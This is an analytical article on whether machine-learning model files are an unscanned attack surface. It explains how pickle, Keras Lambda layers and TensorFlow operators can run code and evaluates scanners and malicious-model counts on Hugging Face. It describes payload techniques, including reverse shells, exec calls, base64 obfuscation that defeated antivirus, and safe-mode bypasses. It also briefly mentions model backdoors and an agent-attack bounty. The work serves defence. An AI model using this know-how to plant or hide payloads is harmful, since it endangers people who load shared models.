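# Protect AI's case that machine-learning model files are an unscanned attack surface

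## How a model file can run code, and what Protect AI argues

Protect AI is an American security company that sells tools for finding dangerous machine-learning models. Since 2023 it has argued that organisations should scan every file used to store or share a model before anyone opens it, because these files can contain working programs and ordinary security software does not check their contents. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security firm, bought the company in July 2025 and now sells the scanning as part of its AI security product.

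A running model consists of objects in a computer's memory. These are mostly arrays of numbers, the weights adjusted during training. The rest describe the layers and operations that turn an input into a prediction. To save or share a model, a program writes these objects to a file, which is called serialization. Loading the file (deserialization) rebuilds the objects, often on someone else's machine, since many organisations download models instead of training their own. A common source is the Hub, a public site run by the company Hugging Face for sharing models and datasets.

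A model file doesn't need to run code. Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, stores only arrays of numbers and some descriptive metadata. Several older formats that are still widely used also store instructions.

### From a saved file to a running command

The best known of these is pickle, Python's general-purpose serialization format. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default for weights saved with PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries. Pickle can save almost any Python object, from a list of names to a trained classifier. It stores the object as a sequence of small instructions that the loader carries out in order. The loader keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the newest item first.

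Some of those instructions import a function by name, and another calls it. According to the documentation for Python's *pickle* module, the file stores only the function's name and the name of its module, so the machine that loads the file must already have the function's code. Both kinds of instruction have a legitimate use. A programmer whose objects are awkward to save can define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and a set of arguments, and the loader recreates the object by calling the function with those arguments. But the format does not distinguish between a function that rebuilds an array and one that deletes a directory.

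The same documentation includes a harmless demonstration, a complete pickle only 35 bytes long. Loading it goes like this:

1. The first instruction gives the module `os` and the function `system`. The loader imports that function, which passes a line of text to the computer's command line, and puts it on the stack.
2. The next two put a marker on the stack and, above it, the text `echo hello world`.
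3. Another gathers everything above the marker into a bundle of arguments, here with one item in it.
4. The instruction `REDUCE` takes the bundle and the function off the stack and calls the function with those arguments. The words "hello world" appear on the screen.
5. The result of the call, a 0 for "no error", goes onto the stack, and the last instruction returns it as the loaded object.

When the user used Python to open a data file, Python ran a command. Changing the line of text in the second step would have made Python run a different command, with all the permissions of whoever loaded the file.

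A pickle can only call functions already on the victim's computer, but every Python installation includes `exec`, which runs text as a program, so an attacker can store a whole program in the file as text. Hugging Face demonstrates this by putting a call to `exec` in front of an ordinary pickled message. When the file is loaded, Python prints the attacker's line and then returns the message intact. Similarly, a tampered model can keep making the same predictions, so its user has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

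Like pickle files, model files from Keras, a library for building neural networks, can carry code. Besides ready-made layers, Keras offers a Lambda layer, into which a developer can put any Python function. Saving the model puts that function in the file, as CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) warned. Since version 2.13, Keras has by default blocked the loading of such layers from its newest file format, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9905* records that the block did not work for the older .h5 files, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12481* describes a way to bypass it in Keras 3.14.0.

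The SavedModel format in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, stores a model's entire computation as a graph of operators. Developers and attackers can both add custom operators, but the standard set already includes `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. The documentation for *ModelScan*, Protect AI's free scanner, shows a model that uses these two operators to copy the user's cloud credentials to another location.

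These formats differ in when the code runs. A pickle payload runs before the model has finished loading, so a user who loads a suspicious file just to inspect it has already run the payload. Code in a SavedModel operator can stay inactive during loading and run when the model makes its first prediction. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, a public set of threat descriptions, also distinguishes load-time from use-time threats, although its entry on custom operators is inconsistent about which kind they are. The document classes Lambda layers as a load-time threat, and Palo Alto Networks flags them even when its scanner has found nothing harmful inside.

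Whether this is a flaw is disputed. Python's documentation warns at the top, "Only unpickle data you trust." TensorFlow's security policy goes further, stating that models are programs, so using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. Google therefore asked the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, not to treat the Lambda layer as a vulnerability, since the documentation already covered it. CERT published its advisory anyway, reasoning that many people who download models have never taken in the warning and may assume that a trusted library will run only its own code. The disagreement is over who is to blame. Google, the Python developers and CERT, none of which was selling a scanner, all agree with Protect AI that loading or using a model file can run code chosen by the file's author.

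### The company and its argument

The congressional record lists Ian Swanson as Protect AI's founder, while Verdict lists him as a co-founder. He had previously led the worldwide AI and machine-learning business at Amazon Web Services and worked on AI strategy at Oracle. The company is based in Seattle and raised money from venture capital firms, including Salesforce's investment arm. It released ModelScan in 2023. In January 2024 it launched Guardian, a commercial scanner and gateway between an organisation and public sites such as the Hub. In April 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced an agreement to buy the company, and Palo Alto Networks (2025) reported the purchase complete on 22 July. Swanson became vice president of product for Prisma AIRS, the platform that took in the scanner.

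The people who make this argument also sell the remedy, and nearly every statement of it ends with a recommendation to buy. ModelScan's documentation points readers to Guardian, and the threat descriptions end with a pitch for Prisma AIRS. This is common in security, where vendors publish much of the research, but Protect AI's own tests and counts need outside support before readers can rely on them much.

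Pieced together from its announcements, the company's case has four premises:

1. Model files can run code.
2. Ordinary security tools do not inspect them.
3. Unsafe files are common.
4. Organisations should therefore scan model files before use.

The last claim is a conclusion, and the three above it are not enough to support it. It also requires that scanners catch enough bad files to be worth running, and that no simpler remedy, such as refusing pickle altogether, would do the job. As evidence that unsafe files are common, Protect AI reported at Guardian's launch that more than 3,300 models on the Hub could run rogue code.

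Protect AI's favourite way to make its case is to compare models with email attachments. Its *Announcing ModelScan* complained that nobody scans models with "the rigor of a PDF file in your inbox", and Swanson repeated the line when Guardian went on sale. It is a good slogan because everyone knows that mail services check attachments. It is also a factual claim about antivirus products and mail filters that is fairly easy to test.

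Swanson took the broader case to Congress before anyone had published a test. He appeared before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 12 December 2023. The House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that he asked the members whether they would eat a slice of cake if nobody knew its baker, ingredients or recipe. He then asked whether any witness, business or agency could produce a full inventory of the models it was running, and answered, "Likely not."

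Swanson (2023) made more specific requests in writing, in *Testimony of Ian Swanson*. He proposed that the government work with NIST, the US standards agency, to draw up a standard for a "machine learning bill of materials", an inventory of the data, algorithms and training processes behind a model. He asked Congress to widen a Senate bill on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, from foundation models that the Defense Department was adopting to all AI and machine-learning assets. He also asked lawmakers to keep listening to start-ups. He wrote that makers and users of AI "must" scan their systems, models and tools, and repair what they find.

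Protect AI sold or ran something that met each of these requests. Its Radar product drew up bills of materials, ModelScan scanned models, and four months earlier the company had bought huntr, a bug bounty site. This overlap does not make the requests wrong, because an agency has to be able to list its models before it can check them, whoever supplies the software. Model files, though, were a small part of what the subcommittee heard. When a member asked how bounties would help, Swanson gave the example of a critical flaw in a model registry, the server software on which teams keep their models. The danger came from the server's code, not from anything inside a model.

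### How antivirus products and Gmail did

Protect AI's *Model Files are Invisible Viruses* is the company's own test of the inbox comparison. It is undated, but it recommends Guardian, which places it around the product's launch in early 2024 or later. The tester, who had spent more than a decade breaking into systems on their owners' behalf, trained a toy classifier on six rows of invented data using XGBoost, a popular library for models built from decision trees. The test used four pickle files:

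- the plain model, with nothing added;
- the model with a reverse shell written in Python, a short program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and hands over a command line;
- the model with the same reverse shell in base64, an encoding that anyone can undo and that changes only how the text looks;
- the model with a Meterpreter shell, a standard piece of the Metasploit attack toolkit that hackers have used for some 20 years.

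Into the Python shell the tester even planted the word "meterpreter", which did nothing except give the antivirus products a hint.

No product flagged the plain model. All of them missed the base64-encoded Python shell. AVG and Avast, two nearly identical products with one owner, caught the readable version of the shell. Microsoft Defender and Bitdefender missed it, and Defender's failure surprised the tester. Malwarebytes detected nothing, not even Meterpreter.

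Gmail's filters also let through both the base64 file and the Meterpreter file, and the latter arrived in the inbox with a notice that Gmail had scanned it. An older announcement helps explain why they got through. Google (2017) said that Gmail blocked certain types of attachment outright, including executable programs and JavaScript, and weighed signals about the sender along with the attachment. A pickle file is neither of those types, even though loading one can do whatever an executable does.

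This is thin evidence for a broad claim. The test used only three harmful files, all made by hand from one toy model, which gives little indication of how often antivirus products miss such files in general. Protect AI reports only whether each product flagged the file. Antivirus software also watches what programs do, so a product that ignored the file on disk might still have cut the connection once someone loaded it. ModelScan detected all the harmful files, but this was expected because the tester had built them with helper code from ModelScan's own repository. The test shows antivirus products missing harmful model files, but it included no malicious PDF, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught a PDF with a comparable payload more often.

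The result is still believable, partly because of how the products failed. AVG and Avast evidently do read model files, since they caught the readable shell. But a trivial change of encoding defeated them, which suggests that they were looking for familiar text and not following the pickle's instructions to see which function it would call. A statement from Hugging Face, which had no reason to exaggerate, also supports the result. The company was already running ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, on the files on the Hub, and it told users that ClamAV "doesn't cover pickle exploits".

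The same documentation shows that "unscanned" is the wrong word for the Hub. By early 2024, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the Hub scanned every uploaded file for malware at each change and warned visitors to any repository with an unsafe file. To make up for what ClamAV missed, it also ran picklescan, an open-source tool that reads a pickle without loading it and lists the functions it would call. The Hub displayed this list beside the file and highlighted suspicious entries. Protect AI thanked picklescan's author, Matthieu Maitre, for inspiring ModelScan.

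Protect AI could fairly have called model files on the Hub "thinly scanned" rather than unscanned. Hugging Face said the picklescan check was not foolproof, kept its lists of safe and unsafe functions on a best-effort basis, and left the final judgement to the user. Neither check was designed to find a Lambda layer or a hostile SavedModel operator. A model sent to an engineer by email or chat got no such check unless the engineer ran one, so Protect AI's complaint was more accurate for those models than for models on the Hub.

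Guardian has since begun working alongside the Hub's own checks, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes. But in September 2025 Trail of Bits, a security firm, still wrote in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that people who download public models had "little to no protection", though it was introducing its own scanner at the time. ModelScan's download page still carries the old slogan that models are "not yet" scanned with the rigor of a PDF.

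## How ModelScan, Guardian and the huntr bounty find unsafe files

To catch what the antivirus products missed, a scanner has to work out which functions a file would call, without calling them itself. Protect AI's first public attempt at this was ModelScan, which it released as open-source software in October 2023 along with two other security tools (Dark Reading, *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source*, 2023).

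Protect AI says ModelScan reads a model file one byte at a time, like a string of text, and looks for signs of unsafe code. It never loads the model, so none of the file's instructions run and the scan itself can't set off an attack. The scan takes about as long as reading the file from disk, which is seconds for most models.

### One scan from start to finish

The documented TensorFlow model that copies the user's cloud credentials makes a good example. The user types `modelscan -p` and the location of the model, and the scan proceeds like this:

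1. ModelScan identifies the format, here SavedModel, and picks the matching scanner. It skips files in formats it does not support and will list them on request.
2. It lists the operators named in the model's graph. With a pickle file, it would list the functions that the instructions import.
3. It compares the names with a denylist. Most operators in a model do arithmetic and match nothing, but `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` are both on the list.
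4. It gives each match one of four severities (low, medium, high or critical) and prints a report.
5. It finishes with an exit code, a number that other programs can read. Here the code is 1, meaning that the scan finished and found something.

The other exit codes matter when a company runs ModelScan automatically. Code 0 means the scan found nothing, 2 that it failed, 3 that the user supplied no supported files, and 4 that the command was wrong. A build system that rejects models only on code 1 will accept files that ModelScan could not scan.

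A match shows that the file names a risky operator, but not why the operator is there. Protect AI therefore tells users to ask the model's creator about it, since data scientists sometimes put code in a model to make their work easier to reproduce. The company gives the model in the example "a firm NO for usage" because that model has no legitimate reason to read credentials.

ModelScan's severity rating depends largely on which function or layer it finds. Russ McRee (2025), in *ModelScan - Protection Against Model Serialization Attacks*, tested it on a PyTorch model that classifies the sentiment of text. ModelScan found no issues in the clean version, but when McRee added a command that read his Google Cloud credentials, it rated the call to `system` critical. When the security blogger Johann, in *Machine Learning Attack Series*, scanned a Keras model with a backdoor in a Lambda layer, ModelScan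 rated it only medium. That rating was for the presence of the layer, and many Lambda layers are harmless. Neither test was hard. McRee adapted his attack from one of ModelScan's own example notebooks, so his result shows little more than that the tool works as documented.

ModelScan builds on picklescan's basic method, mainly by covering more formats. It reads pickle and closely related formats, which PyTorch, XGBoost and scikit-learn (a library of classic machine-learning methods) use. It also reads SavedModel and both Keras formats, the older .h5 and the newer .keras, though users must install optional components for TensorFlow and .h5 files. The current version is 0.8.8.

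### What Guardian adds

Guardian, the commercial scanner, covers more formats and examines each file more deeply. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), by April 2025 Guardian could scan llamafiles, which combine a language model with the program that runs it. It also checked TensorFlow models for architectural backdoors, which it had previously looked for only in ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries. An architectural backdoor is a hidden branch in a model's computation that changes the output when the input contains a chosen trigger. The branch can consist entirely of ordinary arithmetic, so a list of forbidden functions does little to detect it.

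Many model files are archives that contain other files, some of which are archives too. Guardian unpacks them layer by layer and scans the contents. It also checks for archives that could write files where they shouldn't when a user loads the model.

Guardian detects Lambda layers and also examines the code inside them. A November 2024 scan of a repository of unsafe models, Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, shows both kinds of finding. One, marked "Suspicious", is that a Keras model has a Lambda layer that could run code. Another, marked "Unsafe", is that Guardian detected code execution in such a layer. A ModelScan user would have to open the layer and inspect it by hand to tell the two cases apart.

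For models in the .keras format, Guardian also departs from the denylist and uses what is in effect an allowlist. According to Palo Alto Networks, it compares the name of every layer with the names of Keras's standard layers and reports any that don't match, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing a new layer.

But it also reports unfamiliar layers from respectable developers. Google's language model Gemma 2 9B uses a custom layer, and in February 2026 Palo Alto Networks' *google / gemma-2-9b-keras* marked the model "Unsafe" for that reason alone. The verdict seems harsh, since a .keras file does not contain the Python code for its custom layers. The user has to load that code separately, and any danger would come from it. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains how developers can dispute a finding through Insights DB, the public database of scan results.

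Paying customers can decide how much such a finding matters. Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models* describes two kinds of rule. A model fails the scan if it breaks a blocking rule, but if it breaks a non-blocking rule, the product records the finding and still lets the organisation approve the model. A bank, for instance, could block code execution but only log custom layers.

### The bounty that supplies new attacks

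Protect AI uses its own researchers, and pays outsiders through huntr, to discover which functions, layers and archive tricks Guardian should look for. Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 to reward people who found flaws in any kind of open-source software. It had more than 10,000 researchers when Protect AI announced the purchase in August 2023 and narrowed its scope to AI and machine learning. The first contest under Protect AI offered $50,000 for finding bugs in the source code of Transformers, Hugging Face's popular model library. Most of huntr's early bounties were also for bugs in source code.

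Huntr started a separate bounty programme for model files in October 2024, when Guardian began scanning the Hub. Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* lists rewards of up to $3,000 for a new way to attack a format, but only up to $1,500 if the format is pickle. The company sets payments case by case and aims to review reports within 45 days. The top payment was still $3,000 in June 2026, according to huntr's *Select your report type*.

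By April 2025 the programme had brought in more than 200 reports. Protect AI said its teams had worked through them and built the results into Guardian, which applied them automatically to models on the Hub. The company did not mention ModelScan, its free tool, in the announcement, and it advertises Guardian as the product with its "latest scanners". ModelScan users may therefore not get the same protection.

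The company's best example of the system at work is a flaw in Keras, whose safe mode is supposed to stop a model from running code while it loads. NVD's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how a specially made .keras file could run code even with safe mode on. Google rated the flaw 7.3 out of 10, or "high". It became public on 11 March 2025, and Protect AI says Guardian had already alerted Hub users to affected models.

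This is plausible, though the company gives no date for the first alert and does not name the models. Sources also differ on who found the flaw. Protect AI wrote that the huntr community had reported it, and huntr says that its researcher Mevlüt Akçam discovered it before Google filed the official record. But that record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), credits Gabriele Digregorio. The two may well have found it independently. The record also notes a proof of concept and no real attacks, so the affected models on the Hub could have been researchers' demonstrations.

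If Guardian did flag them early, its users had a warning that other Keras users lacked. Such a warning was useful because safe mode proved hard to fix. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) links to Keras 3.9.0 for the fix, but five months after the disclosure, OSV's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) recorded another way to bypass safe mode that worked up to version 3.10.0.

#### What changed in 2026

Palo Alto Networks, which acquired huntr along with Protect AI, has since closed most of the old bounty. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* announced a new format, starting on 12 June 2026, in which contestants try to make an AI agent, such as a mock stockbroker's assistant, do something forbidden. The programme for open-source software stopped taking reports on 30 June and froze a month later. Huntr kept the model-file programme open on its existing terms but plans to turn it into a series of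 challenges eventually.

Huntr said it did this to spare researchers and open-source maintainers the slow work of sorting through reports. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, announced in *huntr.com discontinued* that it would no longer accept reports through the site. It complained that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". By then people were using language models to write most of the reports the foundation received from any source, but it found those from huntr especially sloppy. Apache's complaint concerned reports of software flaws, which its own volunteers had to check. Huntr's staff check the model-file reports, so a large number of poor ones would instead take up Palo Alto Networks' time and slow the supply of new detections to Guardian.

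Nobody outside the company can check how many of the 200 reports described something new, or whether Guardian now detects all of them. Under huntr's *Participation Terms*, researchers assign their rights in a report to Palo Alto Networks and agree not to disclose it to any third party, though they may still use it for non-commercial research and teaching. The model-file programme does not promise an entry in the public catalogue of flaws or a date for publication. Some secrecy is reasonable, since criminals could use a published attack that scanners still miss.

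### How many malicious files the scanners catch

Independent researchers can download and run ModelScan, and some have measured its performance. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models. ModelScan caught 75 of the malicious models (89%) and wrongly flagged 16 of the harmless ones (6%).

The paper says in one sentence that ModelScan raised no false alarms, but its results table lists 16. A later paper, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), confirms the higher figure and attributes it to ModelScan's denylist. The list includes `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object, which ordinary models routinely use. Picklescan also raised 16 false alarms on the same models.

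Kellas and colleagues had built an alternative, PickleBall, which uses an allowlist. It makes a separate list for each machine-learning library, because a single list for all models would either permit too many functions or block too many models. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting from the kind of model the user expects to load, and works out which functions Python needs to rebuild such a model. This takes a median of 14 seconds per library. PickleBall then replaces Python's usual pickle loader with one that permits only those functions. If a file refers to anything else, the loader substitutes a dummy and stops with an error only if something tries to use it.

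PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models, but it also blocked 51 harmless ones, three times as many as ModelScan flagged. The table below adds three other tools that researchers ran on the same models. ModelTracer loads a model and watches what the model does. PyTorch's restricted loader allows only a short, fixed list of functions. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on another scanner, classifies picklescan as a mix of denylist and allowlist.

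| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | denylist | 75 | 16 |
| picklescan | denylist and allowlist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | denylist, applied during loading | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | fixed allowlist | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |

Picklescan leads ModelScan by only four files, too few to rank them. The gap between denylists and allowlists is more informative. A denylist misses any dangerous function that is not on it, and Kellas and colleagues traced five of ModelScan's nine misses to this. An allowlist instead blocks legitimate functions that its makers did not foresee.

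Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall blocked, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Many of these failed because the files and the library used different names for the same function. PickleBall blocked only seven of the other 189 harmless models, or about 4%, which is lower than ModelScan's overall false-alarm rate. However, a false alarm is more disruptive with PickleBall because it stops the model from loading, while a scanner only gives a warning, which the user can investigate before carrying on.

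ModelScan's 89% probably overstates how well it detects malicious models. Of the 84 malicious models in the sample, earlier scanners had found 82 on the Hub, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to show that scanners could miss them. The sample therefore contains hardly any real attacks that had escaped every scanner, and nobody knows how many of those exist. It also contains only pickle files, so the result doesn't measure how well ModelScan handles Keras or TensorFlow models.

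When malicious files are rare, a false-alarm rate of 6% means that most alarms are false. If one model in 1,000 is malicious and a company scans 100,000 models, then at the measured rates ModelScan would catch 89 of the 100 malicious models and flag about 6,300 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 70 would be real. There could be fewer false alarms in practice, because Kellas and colleagues deliberately chose libraries with their own custom classes, and simpler models may trigger fewer alarms.

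### Two models that passed, and Protect AI's answer

Guardian is harder to assess than ModelScan because Kellas and colleagues did not test it. Some evidence comes from ReversingLabs, a security firm that reported in February 2025 that it had found two malicious models on the Hub. Each contained a reverse shell, and the Hub's scanners, which by then included Protect AI's, had marked neither as unsafe. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a screenshot of the scan results for one of the models, in which neither Protect AI's scanner nor ClamAV found a problem.

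The practical danger was limited. The models looked like an experiment, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of hearing about them and had picklescan changed to close one of the gaps. ReversingLabs also had a commercial interest, since it was promoting a product that it said had flagged the files. Still, a reverse shell is one of the simplest payloads, and Protect AI had used one in its own test meant to expose the shortcomings of antivirus companies.

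Protect AI addressed such gaps in general terms two months later, in the April 2025 announcement, which did not mention the ReversingLabs case. The company acknowledged that several huntr reports had shown ways to hide a payload from common scanners. It said that bounty reports and its own research kept extending Guardian's coverage, for example by having it unpack nested archives, and promised fewer misses and false alarms.

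The bounty is a reasonable answer to the complaint that a scanner goes out of date. A single report can improve the scanning of every public model on the Hub, which is more than most companies could arrange for themselves, and the reward gives people a reason to report a gap instead of exploiting it. But the bounty doesn't answer the objection to denylists, because closing a reported gap doesn't show how many others remain. The announcement gave no detection rate that would let a customer estimate the number.

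Guardian's check on Keras layers is a better approach because it works even when nobody has reported the attack. A similar check would matter most for pickle, since Kellas and colleagues found that almost all malicious models on the Hub use it. But in April 2025, Protect AI said Guardian checks pickle files by looking for potentially malicious patterns in the code, which still requires knowing what malicious code looks like.

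## What the reported numbers of unsafe models count

Protect AI's main evidence that unsafe files are common is a pair of totals from its own scanners. It published one in January 2024, when it launched Guardian, and the other in April 2025, six months after Guardian began scanning the Hub. Both count models that could run code, a much larger group than models built to attack someone.

### The two totals

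For the January 2024 survey, described in *Taking Security at Face Value*, Protect AI ran ModelScan on more than 400,000 models from the Hub and found 3,354 (about 0.8%) that used functions able to run arbitrary code when the model loaded or made a prediction. The survey probably covered most of the Hub, since *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) counted 555,755 model repositories there two months later.

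Hugging Face's own checks had not marked 1,347 of the 3,354 models as unsafe, a miss rate of about 40%. Most were missed because Hugging Face looked for dangerous function calls only in pickle files, while ModelScan also read Keras and TensorFlow models. The 40% therefore mainly reflects how many formats each scanner covered.

Protect AI did find a few models that Hugging Face should have caught, including `badmoh/testfirst`, which called `exec`, and `admko/evil_test`, which called `eval`. In other cases the Hub had detected the dangerous call but showed no warning banner. These were failures of the Hub's checks, though the name `evil_test` suggests that model wasn't meant to attract victims. An account named `facebook-llama` looks more worrying because its name implied a link to Meta, and Protect AI thought its owner was probably malicious.

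The April 2025 total is much larger. By April 1, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, the folders where the Hub keeps models. It reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models, an average of about seven per model. If each of those models is one repository, Guardian flagged about 3.7% of the repositories scanned.

Protect AI did not say what it meant by a model. If it was counting versions, the rate falls to 1.2%. It also did not say whether a Lambda layer that stays in a model through three versions counts as one issue or three, so the figure of 352,000 issues is hard to interpret.

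Protect AI's figures don't show that the share of unsafe models more than quadrupled in 15 months, because the company had switched from ModelScan to Guardian, which reads more formats and applies more rules. It had also switched from counting models to counting versions and repositories. The new formats and rules would have raised the count even if nobody had uploaded another bad file. To measure a trend, Protect AI would have to apply one set of rules to older and newer uploads and compare the results.

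### Unsafe, suspicious and malicious

A model file is unsafe if it contains something that can run code when someone loads or uses it, whatever its author intended. It is malicious if its author built it to harm that person. Protect AI labels a file "Suspicious" if it could run code but shows no clear sign of harmful intent. The company also uses "Unsafe" as a label, for findings it considers more serious.

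Two entries in Insights DB set out the distinction for pickle files. Palo Alto Networks describes a model under PAIT-PKL-100 as containing "potentially malicious code which will run when the model is loaded". Protect AI describes the code in a model under PAIT-PKL-101 as including a suspicious operator, but says it "has not been conclusively determined to be malicious". This implies that code under PAIT-PKL-100 has been conclusively determined to be malicious, but the description of PAIT-PKL-100 includes the word "potentially", so neither label is proof that anyone meant harm. Protect AI asks developers whose models fall under PAIT-PKL-101 to correct the problem or explain why their use of the operator is legitimate.

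Researchers don't all define a malicious model the same way. Casey and colleagues counted a model as malicious if it performed any dangerous operation, such as running a command, even though they were looking for models that did so without the user's knowledge. Three cases show how much the count depends on the definition.

The simplest example of an unsafe file that isn't malicious is one with a harmless Lambda layer, such as a layer that rescales the model's inputs. The file is unsafe because the layer contains Python code. JFrog (2025), a software security company that sells a rival scanner, complained that tools on the Hub were labeling every model with a Lambda layer suspicious without checking the code inside. It also showed a legitimate model, downloaded three million times a month, that carried the label.

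A researcher's proof of concept is harder to classify. The model `MustEr/vgg16_light` has a Lambda layer that opens the Windows calculator, a traditional harmless way to show that a file can run commands. The Hub labelled it suspicious. JFrog thought this too mild, wrote of "clear malicious intent", and pointed out that an attacker could replace the calculator with malware. But JFrog had said in an earlier post, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, that its own research team uploaded another model from the MustEr account, so the calculator model was very probably JFrog's own test. "Suspicious" seems about right for a model that was unsafe but not meant to do harm.

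The model `opendiffusion/sentimentcheck` is the most likely of the three to be malicious. Protect AI opened the model's Lambda layer with its commercial scanner and found seven unsafe functions, which together contacted an Amazon cloud address, downloaded a program and ran it with a command disguised in base64. Protect AI did not say what the program did. Still, a model that judges the sentiment of text has no need to download a program, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason to disguise the command.

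ModelScan does not read the code in a Lambda layer, so it would report the same thing for all three models. Each would add one to a total like the one from January 2024.

### What a count of code-running models can tell anyone

Protect AI flags any ability to run code "regardless of intent", because harmful code can look innocuous. An attacker can hide it in a seemingly ordinary script or in a library's extension feature, so a scanner that reads the code and clears the file may be wrong. The rule is sensible for deciding which files to let into a company, since an engineer who wants a sentiment classifier doesn't need one that also opens the calculator, even if its author meant no harm.

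The rule makes for a poor statistic, though, because the total says little about how many attacks there are. The best evidence on this comes from Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, who built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for three months on a copy of the Hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They narrowed 705,991 models down in stages:

1. MalHug searched for risky functions, Lambda layers and TensorFlow operators that read or write files. This is close to what ModelScan does, and MalHug borrowed code from it. The main categories produced 3,960 hits.
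2. Of these, 3,775 were calls to `getattr`, the fetching function behind many of ModelScan's false alarms. The researchers looked at what the calls were fetching and found no abuse.
3. For the other pickle and Keras hits, MalHug recovered the source code and traced where data went, for example from a function that reads system details to one that sends data over a network. It also compared the code with known attack patterns.
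4. Experienced researchers reviewed and classified the results by hand.

At the end, 91 malicious models remained, 76 in pickle formats and 15 with Lambda layers. The first stage had turned up 72 Lambda layers, so most of those were apparently harmless. Overall, roughly one malicious model was found for every 44 hits. If the same ratio held for the 3,354 models in Protect AI's survey, about 80 of them would have been malicious. This is a rough guess, because one model can produce several hits and the two scanners' lists differ. JFrog, using its own scanner, reported a similar figure in February 2024, around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads".

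JFrog later made the same criticism more bluntly. In March 2025 the company analysed all the models on the Hub that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms, many of them caused by `getattr`. In one example, the file's name described it as benign and any detection as a false positive. The file used `getattr` to fetch `forward`, the function a neural network uses to make predictions.

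JFrog published the 96% figure to launch its own scanner on the Hub, so it had a strong incentive to make the existing scanners look bad. But Zhao and colleagues, who had no rival product to promote, found that `getattr` made up 95% of the hits in the models they examined. Hugging Face likewise says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

Protect AI could reply that flagging a model that runs harmless code is not a false alarm, because its rule ignores intent. That is a fair answer for the calculator model, but not for a model that uses `getattr` to fetch `forward`. Fetching `forward` gives an attacker nothing, and a scanner can read that name in the file.

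The 96% can't be applied to the 51,700 models in Protect AI's April 2025 total, because JFrog's figure covers only pickle warnings, while the total also includes Keras layers, archives and more. JFrog also counted over 28,000 models on the Hub marked "suspicious". If most of those labels came from Guardian, about half of the 51,700 models carried only that milder label.

Even without false alarms, the reported numbers would not be an exact count of attacks, because scanners also miss malicious models. JFrog found a model that the Hub listed as safe even though it downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* cautions customers about both false alarms and missed malicious models.

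### Test files on the Hub

Some of the files that look most like attacks are demonstrations. JFrog wrote in its 2024 post that most "malicious" payloads on the Hub were attempts by researchers or bounty hunters to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes.

Protect AI's own bounty programme, huntr, has added to the test files on the Hub. The public repository *CoreML .mlmodel MFV PoC* contains one that its author says is part of a huntr submission. The account ScrynStore has 51 models, and every name on the first page of its list ends in "-poc", for proof of concept. ScrynStore's page doesn't mention huntr, so these models may have nothing to do with the bounty. Neither page shows that its files were on the Hub by April 2025.

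The share of such files in Protect AI's total is unknown, but the bounty's contribution was probably small. Huntr had received just over 200 reports on model files by then. Even if each report had involved ten test files on the Hub, those files would make up about 4% of the 51,700 models. Test files affect counts of malicious models much more, because those counts are a few hundred at most and a bounty hunter's reverse shell can look just like a criminal's.

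Reading the code by hand does not always show whether a model was uploaded to do harm. Ten of the 91 models that Zhao and colleagues found came from an account called star23 and contained working reverse shells that connected to addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The account's owner had labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them. JFrog, which had found nearly identical payloads, set up a decoy machine full of fake secrets and connected it to the attacker's server. The connection ended after a day without anyone sending a command. But users' complaints about one of star23's models suggested that they were victims, and Hugging Face blocked it.

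Zhao and colleagues' classification also has a category for proofs of concept, so even 91 seems too high a count of models built to do harm.

### Other counts of malicious models

JFrog has published several more figures since its count of 100 models in February 2024. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, from JFrog's annual review, that malicious models on the Hub had increased 6.5 times in 2024. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* credits JFrog with a count of 400 among more than a million models. When its scanner joined the Hub in March 2025, JFrog described 25 models as "zero-day malicious", presumably meaning that nobody had reported them before. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counted 495, all with live payloads such as reverse shells, credential theft and system commands.

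These figures suggest that the number of malicious models is growing, but their share of the Hub may not be, because the Hub itself grew about sixfold between March 2024 and November 2026.

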